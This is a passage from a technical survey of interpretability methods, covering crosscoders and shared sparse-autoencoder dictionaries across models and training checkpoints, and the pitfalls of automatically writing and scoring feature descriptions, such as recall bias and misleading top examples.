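In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a newly trained ability ends up in the reserved part. They used 36 dedicated and 12 standard crosscoders to compare Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call external tools. Steering the trained model with a single reserved latent raised the share of correct tool calls by 65 percentage points. The best single latent from a standard crosscoder raised it by 47.5 points, and 33 latents together raised it by 70.

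The reserved latent is more convenient, but its advantage is uncertain because the results being compared are the best of many settings, each tested on 40 prompts, and their confidence intervals overlap. The latent also responds mainly to the markers around a tool call, so it may do more to trigger the tool-call format than to supply the skill.

Some of the tool-use ability lay outside the latents reserved for the trained model. When Shportko and colleagues replaced the base model's activations with reconstructions from the dedicated crosscoders, the base model's share of correct tool choices rose from zero to an average of 6.1%, although it never produced the required format. The base model's decoder has no access to the trained model's reserved latents, so these cannot have supplied the improvement directly. They did not try to find the base model's best tool use through prompting, so it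 may have had some of the ability from the start.

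## One dictionary for several model families or training checkpoints

Model diffing uses a common dictionary to find differences between models. A common dictionary could also save work. Researchers now train a new SAE for each model and describe its latents, often tens of thousands, from scratch. If the same latents served many models, one set of descriptions would be enough. A dictionary can also cover checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, so that researchers can follow a latent from its first appearance to the end of training.

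### Why a crosscoder needs every model

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) builds one dictionary for four base models from different developers: Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Activation vectors have 1,152 entries in Gemma and 2,048 in the other three models, and their typical magnitude differs by a factor of about a thousand across the four. The models also tokenize text differently. A crosscoder's separate encoders and decoders handle the different widths, and the alignment procedure from *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* handles the different tokenizations.

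A standard crosscoder needs activations from every model at once, because it combines them to compute a single value for each latent. That value does not show which model made the latent active.

Yu, Ye and colleagues found in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) that leaving the other inputs empty is unreliable. Their crosscoders covered a small student model before and after it learned from a stronger teacher, and the teacher itself. The student's activations before and after differed by only 7 to 12% of their length, so crosscoder training fixed the sum of the two student encoders but barely constrained each one. Suppose both versions have an activation of 2 and the latent's value should also be 2. Encoder weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give this value, and so do 1.5 and −0.5. Reading the first version alone gives 1 with the first pair of weights and 3 with the second.

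Their remedy is to enter the same version's activation in both student slots, which gives 2 either way. With this change, over 98% of the student's frequently active latents changed in frequency by less than 20%, and none appeared or disappeared. The remedy works only when the two inputs are almost interchangeable, so it does not help with Llama and Gemma.

### How SharedSAE works

Ognev and colleagues gave each model its own value for every latent. The models share only a list of 32,768 latents and, during training, which 128 of them are active on each token.

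The first step is to align the text by extending the procedure used for Llama and Qwen to four models. One token per model was enough for a match in 93% of cases. The rare failures came from long strings of digits and from scripts such as Khmer, where a tokenizer can split a single character.

The next step selects the active latents. With $a_m$ as model $m$'s list of latent values, the selection is

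$$I = \mathrm{TopK}_{128}\Big(\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m \rVert}\Big).$$

Suppose one model has the values (400, 300, 0) for three latents, another has (0, 3, 4), and only one latent can be active. The plain sum is largest for the first latent, which is zero in the second model. After normalisation, the values are (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), and the sum is largest for the second latent, which is nonzero in both models. Each model then keeps its original value for that latent, 300 or 3. In a trial run without normalisation, Gemma accounted for 93% of the total, and Llama and OLMo for almost nothing.

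Half of the time, the values of one randomly drawn model determine which latents are selected for all four models. This prepares the dictionary for use with a single model. In a trial run without this step, Gemma's explained variance fell from 0.727 to 0.155 when only Gemma's values were used to select the latents.

Finally, each decoder has to reconstruct its model's activation from that model's own values and also from every other model's values, rescaled to the right overall size. This cross-reconstruction ties a latent's index to the same content in every model. When Ognev and colleagues left it out, reconstructions from a model's own values were about as good, but reconstructions from another model's values explained only 4% of the variance, down from 60%.

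### Comparison with USAE, SPARC and a crosscoder

Two earlier methods from work on vision and multimodal models also use a shared list of latents. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), or USAE, one randomly chosen model encodes each batch, and each model's decoder reconstructs that model's activations from the resulting latents. *SPARC* (2025) scales every activation to length one and selects latents using the summed values of all models, but it is not trained to select them using one model's values alone. Ognev and colleagues trained both methods and a standard crosscoder on their four language models.

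In the table, "joint" means the values of all four models determine which latents are active, and "solo" means only one model's values do. Predictive performance is 1 if replacing the activations with their reconstructions doesn't worsen the model's predictions, and 0 if it worsens them as much as replacing the activations with their average. The last column gives the median correlation between a latent's values in two models on the same text. For separate SAEs, the correlation is between each latent and its best match in the other model's SAE.

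| Dictionary | Explained variance | Predictive performance | Correlation between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 0.831 | 0.963 | 0.43 |
| SharedSAE, solo | 0.803 | 0.957 | 0.79 |
| SharedSAE, joint | 0.799 | – | 0.90 |
| USAE | 0.760 | 0.925 | 0.00 |
| SPARC, solo | 0.613 | 0.770 | 0.00 |
| SPARC, joint | 0.732 | – | 0.94 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.882 | – |

With solo selection, SharedSAE explains 96.6% as much variance as the separate SAEs. It has as many parameters as the four SAEs together, so it may reduce the work of describing features but not the work of training.

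Gemma's score of 0.233 lowers the crosscoder's average to 0.574, which understates its performance on the other three models. Those score 0.68 to 0.69, still well below SharedSAE's 0.79 to 0.80 for the same models. However, the crosscoder represents all four models with the same 128 values, while SharedSAE computes 128 values for each. The crosscoder also has no solo version, so it can't be compared directly with solo SharedSAE.

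### Joint and solo selection

Joint selection makes the same latents active in all four models. A latent's values are therefore zero on the same tokens in every model, which guarantees some correlation. SPARC looks better than SharedSAE under joint selection. Solo selection is the fairer test, and it matches how someone with only one model would use the dictionary. With solo selection, SharedSAE's correlation falls only to 0.79, while SPARC's falls to zero.

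The median correlation of zero makes SPARC look worse than it is. Gemma's values select only about 7,700 of SPARC's latents, while those of Llama and OLMo select about 31,000 each, many of them very rarely. The median mostly reflects these rare latents. In the pairs that include Gemma, where the comparison covers only the core of latents that both models select, the correlations are 0.74 to 0.77. On a typical token, SPARC's four separate selections share 49 of 128 latents, compared with 59 for SharedSAE.

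Solo selection also leaves SharedSAE with some advantage, because its training directly rewards agreement between models. The agreement extends beyond the training text, with a median correlation of 0.72 on Wikipedia. Ognev and colleagues also found only 24 latents that respond in a single model, 21 of them in Gemma. This is only weak evidence that the models have few exclusive features, because training that rewards agreement discourages the dictionary from learning such features. Dedicated feature crosscoders have the opposite bias, toward finding exclusive features.

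Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, object that USAE and SPARC align only the indices of the latents, because each model keeps its own decoder directions. Their method uses one decoder common to all models and a private decoder for each model. On three vision models, the common decoder alone explained 54% of the variance, and both decoders together explained 60%. The objection also applies to SharedSAE, but descriptions can be reused as long as each index means the same thing in every model. In an early version of SharedSAE, for example, latent 8,319 was most active on the same 15 occurrences of the word "free" in all four models.

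### Reusing descriptions and attaching new models

To test how well descriptions transfer between models, Ognev and colleagues sampled 100 latents and gave each a single description, based on its strongest examples across all models. They scored the descriptions with FADE, whose measures include clarity, meaning how specific and unambiguous a description is. They tested transfer only on the roughly 17% of descriptions with a clarity of at least 0.9 in at least one model. These descriptions had an average clarity of 0.85 across all four models. That average includes the model in which each description passed the filter, so the average for the others must be somewhat lower.

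Good descriptions therefore mostly transfer, but they are rare. Sharing a dictionary does not seem to cause the low pass rate. When Ognev and colleagues applied the same threshold in each model separately, 10.6% of cases passed for the shared dictionary, compared with 4 to 10% for the separate SAEs.

A latent that responds to the same texts in two models may not have the same effect in both. The FADE score for causal effects was low (0.21) and its correlation between models was only 0.37, compared with 0.93 for clarity. In a test with 12 latents, steering at a moderate strength raised the share of texts showing the intended concept by 16 to 22 percentage points in every model. Latents for broad topics such as geology worked best, while those for single tokens such as month names had no effect at any strength.

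To attach a new model, Ognev and colleagues freeze everything they have already trained and train an encoder and decoder for the new model. Half of the time, this training uses the latents selected by the original models, and otherwise it uses latents selected from the new model's values alone. When they left out each of the four original models in turn and attached it afterwards, the attached model reached on average 98% of its own SAE's explained variance. Qwen3.5 2B, which has a different attention mechanism in three quarters of its layers, reached 97%, but it reached less than half of its SAE's level when the training never used latents selected from its own values. Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a fine-tuned version of one of the original models, matched its own SAE.

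The new encoder and decoder are as large as those of an SAE, so attaching another model avoids the work of describing the latents again but does not reduce training. The frozen list presumably also has no latent for a concept that only the new model represents. All the models had between one and two billion parameters, and the training text was English.

### Following latents through pretraining

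Checkpoints of one model have the same tokenizer and width, so a standard crosscoder can align them directly. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) did this for the middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints of each and up to 98,304 latents. They measured how strongly a latent is present at each checkpoint by the length of its decoder vector there.

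Shrinkage can make decoder lengths misleading, but Ge and colleagues used a penalty that levels off for large values, which should reduce shrinkage. They also trained linear probes on each checkpoint's activations to predict when a latent is active. The probe's error tended to be smaller when the latent's decoder vector for that checkpoint was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87.

Most latents developed in one of two ways. Some were present in the randomly initialised model, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Most decoder directions also turned sharply around step 1,000, becoming nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions, and then rotated slowly. Most of the new latents lasted for more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints, which is nearly all of the 21 checkpoints from step 1,000 onward.

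In Pythia-6.9B, latents that depend on the previous token formed between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that respond to a repeated sequence mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000. More complex latents tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31.

A latent can disappear during training even though the model still represents the concept. Ge and colleagues found three latents for long passages of repeated text, each present during a different period of training, with abrupt changes between them. Larger dictionaries split this concept among more latents. Ge and colleagues suspect that the concept's activation pattern changes slightly during training, but the number of features that seem to appear or disappear clearly also depends on the size of the dictionary.

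The researchers tested the latents' causal role on tasks such as choosing the verb after "The teachers near the desk". They estimated how much each latent contributes to the right answer and set the top contributors to zero. Removing a few tens of latents disrupted performance, and keeping only those latents restored it. Random latents had far less effect. On a harder task, identifying which of two named people receives an object, removing the top latents also disrupted performance, but keeping only them did not restore it.

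Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, aligned only two or three checkpoints at a time, chosen where grammatical accuracy or the activations changed sharply. They used versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM with about a billion parameters each, and 16,384 latents. To date a latent, they compared its effects on the choice between a correct and an incorrect verb form. With $E_1$ and $E_2$ as the estimated effects of setting the latent to zero at an earlier and a later checkpoint, their measure is

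$$\mathrm{RelIE} = \frac{|E_2|}{|E_1| + |E_2|}.$$

A value near 0 means the latent matters only at the earlier checkpoint, and a value near 1 means it matters only at the later one. With three checkpoints, each gets a share of the total. For Pythia checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, a latent for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. In general, latents for particular words and word endings gave way to latents for grammatical classes, and this continued after accuracy had stopped improving. A latent for "man" had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46. It would be odd for a model to drop this feature and learn it again, so another latent may have taken its place at the middle checkpoint.

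In the multilingual model BLOOM, many early latents responded to only one language, and later ones more often covered several. But for French, English, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap between the most important latents fell slightly between 6 and 55 billion training tokens, then rose between 55 and 341 billion. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer latents with the other languages.

Bayazit and colleagues checked their estimates by setting the ten most important latents for each task to zero, one at a time, and measuring each latent's relative effect at the two checkpoints. RelIE had an average rank correlation of about 0.95 with these measurements, compared with 0.79 for relative decoder norms in Pythia and 0.84 in OLMo. This supports the estimates of each latent's effect, but it does not test whether the crosscoder aligned the checkpoints correctly. Their crosscoders used an L1 penalty, which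 can wrongly shrink a latent's decoder to zero at one checkpoint. RelIE would then also be wrong, because the latent can have no effect there. Decoupling could also split one lasting feature into two latents, one that seems to vanish and one that seems to emerge.

Both causal checks also depend on the checkpoint's unembedding, the matrix that turns the last layer's activation into scores for the next token. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, trained a crosscoder on the weights of this matrix and found that in Pythia it changes most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, a period that includes step 1,000. At that step, Pythia-1B's matrix scored "is" above "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", but the final checkpoint's matrix scored "are" higher when applied to the same activation. A latent may therefore carry the right information before it visibly affects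 the output, so a date early in training may be too late if it is based on causal effects. Decoder lengths at a middle layer do not have this problem.

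## How latents get their descriptions, and why top examples mislead

Researchers usually identify a latent by its description. In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, for example, Claude chose latents for closer study by reading their descriptions. Language models usually write and test these descriptions. Both steps rely on small samples of text, and the usual ways of choosing these samples hide certain errors.

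### Writing and testing a description

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for neurons. GPT-4 read excerpts that strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, along with the activation on each token, and wrote a short description. It then predicted the neuron's activations on a set of excerpts, using only the description. The correlation between the predicted and real activations is the simulation score. OpenAI released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in the model. The vast majority scored poorly, but more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8.

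Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a cheaper version for SAEs. It has four steps:

1. Run the model and its SAE on 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent is active.
2. For each latent, choose 40 excerpts of 32 tokens that activate it. These can be the strongest examples or a sample from the whole range of strengths.
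3. Mark the active tokens, add their strengths, and have a language model (Llama 3.1 70B) write a short description of what the excerpts have in common.
4. Give a judge model the description and a mixture of other excerpts, and measure how well it can tell which ones activate the latent.

The last step usually takes one of two forms. In detection, the judge decides whether a whole excerpt activates the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the judge decides whether they are the ones that activate the latent. A description that names the right tokens but ignores their context can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection, so it helps to use both.

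The judge doesn't have to predict how strong the activation is in either test. Paulo and colleagues argue that this loses little, because a latent is zero on almost all text and the main thing to predict is whether it is active. Leaving out strength also saves money. They estimate that scoring 100,000 latents, with Llama as the judge and 100 excerpts per latent, costs about $590 with detection, $680 with fuzzing and $3,600 with simulation. When people rated how well 81 descriptions fitted particular excerpts, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

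### The "don't stop" neuron

Bills and colleagues credit their teammate Leo Gao with noticing that the descriptions were too broad. His example was a neuron that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Gao and colleagues later recounted that a description covering every use of "stop" still gets a high score.

For example, suppose a corpus of 10 million tokens contains the word "stop" 1,000 times. A latent is active on 50 of these, 30 after "don't" and 20 after "can't", and nowhere else. A description's recall is the share of activating texts that fit it, and its precision is the share of fitting texts that activate the latent. The detection test uses 50 excerpts that activate the latent and 50 random ones that do not.

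| Description | Recall | Precision | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" | 100% | 5% | almost 100% |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| "Stop" after "don't" or "can't" | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first description is wrong about 950 uses of "stop", but only about one random excerpt in 300 contains the word. In six tests out of seven, none of the 50 negatives contains it, and the judge gets everything right. The second description is wrong about only 20 uses, but all 20 are among the excerpts that activate the latent, which make up half of the test. The test therefore penalises a slightly too narrow description and passes one that is far too broad, a problem called recall bias. If the 50 negatives were other uses of "stop", the first description would do no better than guessing.

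The excerpts used to write the description have a similar gap. They all contain "don't stop" or "can't stop", so they all contain "stop", and none shows a case where the word appears and the latent is inactive. The broad description and the exact one therefore both fit every excerpt the describing model was given.

In model diffing, this kind of error could make a small difference between models look large. If the "don't stop" latent were exclusive to a fine-tuned model, researchers might report that fine-tuning had given the model a new concept of stopping, when it had only changed how the model handles a phrase. Gao and colleagues add that the problem gets worse as dictionaries grow, because the latents become sparser and more specific.

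In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 scoring methods for this weakness, using neurons and linear probes from vision and language models. They took the inputs that contain a unit's concept and added an equal number of random inputs, to imitate a description twice as broad as it should be. Any useful score should fall after this change. The correlation between labels and activations fell for over 99% of units when they sampled inputs uniformly, but for only 60% when half of the sample came from the strongest activations.

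Balanced accuracy, which weights activating and non-activating inputs equally, fell for only 54%. The research group EleutherAI used this measure for detection and fuzzing in a 2024 post on an early version of Paulo's pipeline. Oikarinen and colleagues found that scores fail to fall because the concepts are rare. When a concept occurs in more than 10% of inputs, nearly all the scores fall when the extra labels are added, but the drop shrinks as the concept gets rarer. SAE training is designed to make latents activate rarely, so they are especially hard to test this way.

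EleutherAI acknowledged that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision. It also had language models write new sentences to fit each description. For a significant fraction of descriptions, these sentences did not activate the latent.

### Neuron descriptions with high scores

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked how accurate the best GPT-4 descriptions were. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with a simulation score of at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether that text fit the description.

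Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, for an F1 score of 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored zero, so the real ones contained some information, but they were wrong very often. A neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the gap between the two sets of scores to the choice of test excerpts. Bills and colleagues had computed each simulation score from ten excerpts, five with the strongest activations and five random. If a share $p$ of the corpus contains a counterexample to the description, the chance that the five random excerpts include one is

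$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p ,$$

which is tiny for any specific word or phrase. This explains how descriptions with poor precision got high scores, but recall was even lower than precision, and excessive breadth cannot cause that. Part of the reason is probably that Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, while the simulation score had tested the descriptions only on the strongest activations and random text. Many neurons are also polysemantic, so a description that covers one meaning misses the others. SAE latents should have less of this second problem, and the figures do not carry over to them directly.

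The descriptions can also be too vague to test cleanly. More than 30% of the GPT-4 descriptions contain the phrase "related to". It is unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes pasta, or whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" predicts that the neuron is active on question marks. Any precision figure therefore depends partly on how the tester reads the description.

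### What else the examples leave out

Top examples also leave out weak activations, which can have a different meaning. EleutherAI found that a latent's weak activations tend to be less related to what its strong ones have in common. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from the strongest examples were more concise and better at ruling out random text than descriptions written from a sample across all strengths, but missed many of the weaker activations. Descriptions from the wider sample covered more of these but were sometimes too broad to be meaningful.

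Descriptions based on top examples can therefore be too narrow, because they leave out weaker activations with another meaning, or too broad, because they leave out a condition that all the strong examples happen to meet. Sampling examples across activation strengths helps only with the first problem. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of SAE training, uses up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the activation range.

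How well a latent can be described also depends on the kind of dictionary. Gao and colleagues used a method that takes little compute and describes each latent by short word patterns instead of sentences. The patterns' recall was more than 1.5 times as high for TopK SAEs as for SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, and their precision was only slightly lower. Recall was probably higher because TopK leaves fewer weak activations to explain.

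Another source of error is a corpus that covers only one kind of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activate individual neurons in BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. A description based on only one of these corpora would have been clear but misleading. The researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four corpora.

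Two annotators independently looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Some sets held the top examples for a neuron in BERT, some held the top examples for a random direction in its activation space, and some held random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets, 82% of the random-direction sets and 14% of the random-sentence sets. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each corpus occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to resemble each other. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore poor evidence that a direction has a meaning of its own.

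The illusion may be weaker for SAE latents, because a latent can be inactive throughout a corpus that lacks its feature, whereas every direction in BERT has ten top sentences in any corpus. Paulo and colleagues found that switching away from the SAE's training corpus made little difference to description scores, but it did affect which latents they could describe. In a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, 30% were active fewer than 200 times in their 10 million tokens, compared with 15% when the text was closer to the SAE's training data.

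Short excerpts can also cut off the context a latent depends on. Paulo and colleagues expect their 32-token excerpts to fail for latents that track something over a longer passage, such as a topic introduced a page earlier. Using longer excerpts would mean showing the describing model fewer examples or paying for a stronger model.

A description of the texts that activate a latent may not show what the latent does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might be preparing the model to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. EleutherAI describes a latent in a Pythia model that is active on assorted function words and punctuation. The pattern makes sense only when you see which tokens the latent makes more likely, which include "her", "she" and "herself". Paulo and colleagues found a similar latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes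 the model write words related to reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6, where 0.5 is chance.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the neuron descriptions help find neurons that affect a task. In one test, GPT-2 XL completes "The capital of Canada is". The researchers took neurons described as relating to locations, replaced their values with the values they take when the prompt names another country, and checked whether the model then named that country's capital. On most such tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as random ones. Neurons chosen by measuring which ones respond to the relevant words had far more effect.

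### Latents that stay silent on similar texts

An accurate summary of a latent's examples doesn't show whether the latent responds to other texts of the same kind. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured this without using descriptions. They collected 15 excerpts for each latent, ten of them top examples, and cut each to the active token plus ten tokens on either side. They then gave the excerpts to GPT-4.1-mini, which generated ten new texts of the same kind. A latent's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it.

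In early trials, GPT-4.1-mini also received an automatically written description of each latent. The new texts then activated the latent less often, apparently because some descriptions were too general. This is modest but direct evidence that descriptions of SAE latents can be too general.

The main test used a dictionary of about a million latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of the latents tested, 1,347 had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Among these, 82 (6%) were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 of the 82 were active on no more than a fifth. A latent's sensitivity, the share of new texts on which it was active, had a correlation of only 0.24 with its interpretability score, so a high score is weak evidence of high sensitivity.

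GPT-4.1-mini might have written bad imitations. To check, the researchers mixed 62 new texts that had failed to activate high-scoring latents with real examples and texts written for other latents. Human raters, who did not know which was which, called 79% of the failed texts and 83% of the real examples indistinguishable from the latent's examples. They rated only one failed text as unrelated.

This shows that people could not see why the latent did not activate, but there may still have been a reason. If a latent activates on "don't stop", a reader who had not noticed "don't" in its examples might accept "the bus will stop here" as a perfect match. Low sensitivity can mean that a latent has arbitrary gaps, or that it activates on a narrower pattern than people recognise.

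Tian and colleagues left out latents with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens. They also left out latents that stayed active on fewer than 90% of their own excerpts once these were shortened, since a failure on new texts would then prove nothing. That left 2,061 of the 10,000 latents sampled. The 6% therefore applies to relatively common latents that need little context, and the rate among the rest is unknown.

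Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew. For Gemma 2 2B, the average was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those of about a million. The decline remained when the researchers controlled for how often latents were active, so the rarer latents in wider dictionaries don't fully explain it. It also appeared in all seven types of SAE they tested on a smaller scale. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate in some of the cases it should cover because a more specific latent activates instead. At a given width, sensitivity was slightly higher when more latents were active per token.

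### Bad descriptions and bad latents

When a description matches a latent poorly, the problem can be the description or the latent. Suppose again that a latent described as "the word 'stop'" is active on 50 of 1,000 uses of the word. If these are the uses after "don't" and "can't", the latent is fine and only the description needs correcting. If the 50 uses have nothing in common that the other 950 lack, the problem is the latent, because only a list of the uses would describe it accurately. In both cases the description has a recall of 100%, a precision of 5% and an almost perfect detection score.

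Tian's test can help separate them. New texts modelled on the first latent's examples would mostly contain "don't stop" or "can't stop" and activate it. For the second latent, only about one new text in twenty would do so.

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for sorting such cases. Three language models each describe a latent, and three tests score the descriptions. The researchers treat agreement as a sign of reliability, though they accept that the models may share biases. People then categorise selected latents, and a classifier uses their judgements to categorise the rest. Three experts used the tool on a dictionary of 16,384 latents.

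A description can fail because it misses a pattern in the wording, such as a shared prefix, or in the context, such as a topic or tone. A better description could fix either problem. A latent can fail because its examples have no common pattern, or because it shares a concept with another latent and the boundary between them is arbitrary. Kim and colleagues give the example of two latents that each respond to some mathematical terms, with no discernible difference between the two sets. Each latent looks meaningful by itself, so testing latents one at a time misses the problem. Fixing it would require a different dictionary.

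Descriptions can also be too vague to tell latents apart, even when people write them. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 hand-described latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Of these, 82.1% had exactly the same description as at least one other latent, and 101 were described as "plural nouns".

Some of this repetition is harmless. The 101 latents came from 18 layers and four kinds of model component, so some may be copies of one feature that a crosscoder would merge. Repeated descriptions are more worrying within a single dictionary, because the latents there must differ in some way the description leaves out.

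### How many descriptions are accurate

Many latents have accurate descriptions. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used SAEs on Gemma 2 2B to find properties that distinguish AI-written text from human writing. In an informal check, they had language models turn some of the descriptions into regular expressions, which are exact search patterns, and compared the matches with the latents' activations. About half of these descriptions were nearly perfect, with an F1 score of at least 99.5%, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

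This check is much stricter than detection with random negatives because it counts every place where the pattern occurs. It works best for latents tied to particular words or punctuation, such as one for the word "thorough" in peer reviews, which are probably the easiest to describe. Recall bias affected half of the descriptions, even though the describing model was given examples from across the range of activation strengths and some texts that did not activate the latent.

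In Tian and colleagues' test, 94% of the latents with high interpretability scores were active on more than half of the new texts. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions of SAE latents score much higher than descriptions of neurons, and that descriptions by Llama 3.1 70B score about as well as those written by a person. Much of the remaining error may therefore come from the choice of examples rather than from the model that writes the descriptions.

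Dugan and colleagues also had Gemini paraphrase real documents to remove only what each latent's description mentions. Among latents with a description score above 0.7, this changed the targeted latent's activation by 0.37 to 0.74 on a normalised scale, depending on the detector and the kind of text. Other latents changed by 0.07 to 0.27. The descriptions therefore capture something the latents depend on. But the test cannot show that a description is too broad. If a latent responds only to "don't stop" but its description says "stop", removing every "stop" also removes every "don't stop", so the activation still changes.

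Some wrong descriptions fit every example in the corpus, so researchers cannot catch them by sampling it more carefully. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a latent that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears in the corpus without "Hello" before it, the description "the name Tom" will pass every test on that corpus. To find the mistake, someone has to write a new sentence in which "Tom" appears without "Hello" before it.

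## Ways of writing and testing better descriptions

Several newer methods use a language model to write new test sentences, or change the information given to the describing model. Most of them do best on tests that resemble their own evidence or training signal, so a higher score may mean only that a method has become good at that test. Using several tests that catch different mistakes helps with this.

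### Four measures of fit

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, score each description in four ways.

| Measure | What it compares | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | The latent's activation on texts that a language model writes from the description, and on random texts | The description is too imprecise to reproduce the pattern |
| Responsiveness | Its activation on natural texts that contain the concept, according to a judge model, and on texts that do not | The concept does not go with stronger activations |
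| Purity | The latent's strongest activations and the judge's labels for the same natural texts | The latent also responds to something else |
| Faithfulness | The model's output with the latent at zero and at various other strengths | The latent does not make the model write about the concept |

Clarity and responsiveness are both scored as $|2P - 1|$, where $P$ is the probability that a text with the concept activates the latent more strongly than a text without it. Purity is the average precision, which is high when the texts that activate the latent most strongly all contain the concept. Faithfulness is $(R_{\max} - R_0)/(1 - R_0)$, where $R_0$ is the share of outputs that contain the concept when the latent is set to zero, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any steering strength. The score is zero if steering never raises the share. An increase from 10% to 55% gives 0.5.

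The "don't stop" latent shows why clarity is needed. With the description "the word 'stop'", responsiveness and purity would be close to 1, because the strongest natural examples all contain the word and few other examples do. But if only 5% of newly written sentences with "stop" activate the latent, $P$ is about 0.525 (counting ties as half), and clarity is 0.05. Puri and colleagues found this problem in a real latent, which was described as "belt" but responds to the expression "under someone's belt".

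In tests on Gemma 2 2B, descriptions of SAE latents had lower clarity than descriptions of neurons (0.57 against 0.67) but higher responsiveness and purity. One would expect this if latents are more specific than neurons but their descriptions are not specific enough. Average faithfulness was low for both, at about 0.16 for latents and 0.01 for neurons. The faithfulness measure misses latents that suppress a concept, and it does not check whether the steered text still makes sense.

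### More examples and closer negatives

Giving the describing model more activating examples helps only a little. When Puri and colleagues increased the number from 5 to 50, the clarity of SAE descriptions rose from 0.56 to 0.60. Neither adding examples nor sampling them across activation strengths corrects recall bias, because the prompt still lacks similar texts on which the latent does not activate.

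In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) search for non-activating sentences that closely resemble the activating ones. For the "don't stop" latent, these should include other uses of "stop". The paper also splits each description into parts, so that it can cover a latent with several meanings, and refines it over several rounds. Both changes improved the descriptions, and the more similar non-activating sentences exposed biases in existing methods. However, the search can only find sentences in the corpus, so it would not correct the description of the "Tom" latent.

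### Describing what a latent promotes

Texts that activate a latent may not show its effect on the output. An early EleutherAI pipeline gave the model writing the descriptions a list of the tokens each latent makes more likely. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested whether this kind of evidence could replace activating texts.

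Two methods describe a latent by its effect on the model's output. Vocabulary projection applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix directly to the latent's decoder direction, which gives a score for every token. GPT-4o mini then writes a description from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. This takes very little compute, but it skips the layers between the latent and the output, and it works less well for early layers. Token change keeps those layers. It runs 32 short random texts through the model with the latent fixed at a high value and records which tokens' scores change most.

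The baseline was the usual description written from top examples. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not, and a description passed if the first five activated it more on average. In the output test, a judge read three sets of steered texts and picked the set that matched the description. One set came from the latent and two from random latents, so a random guess would be right one time in three.

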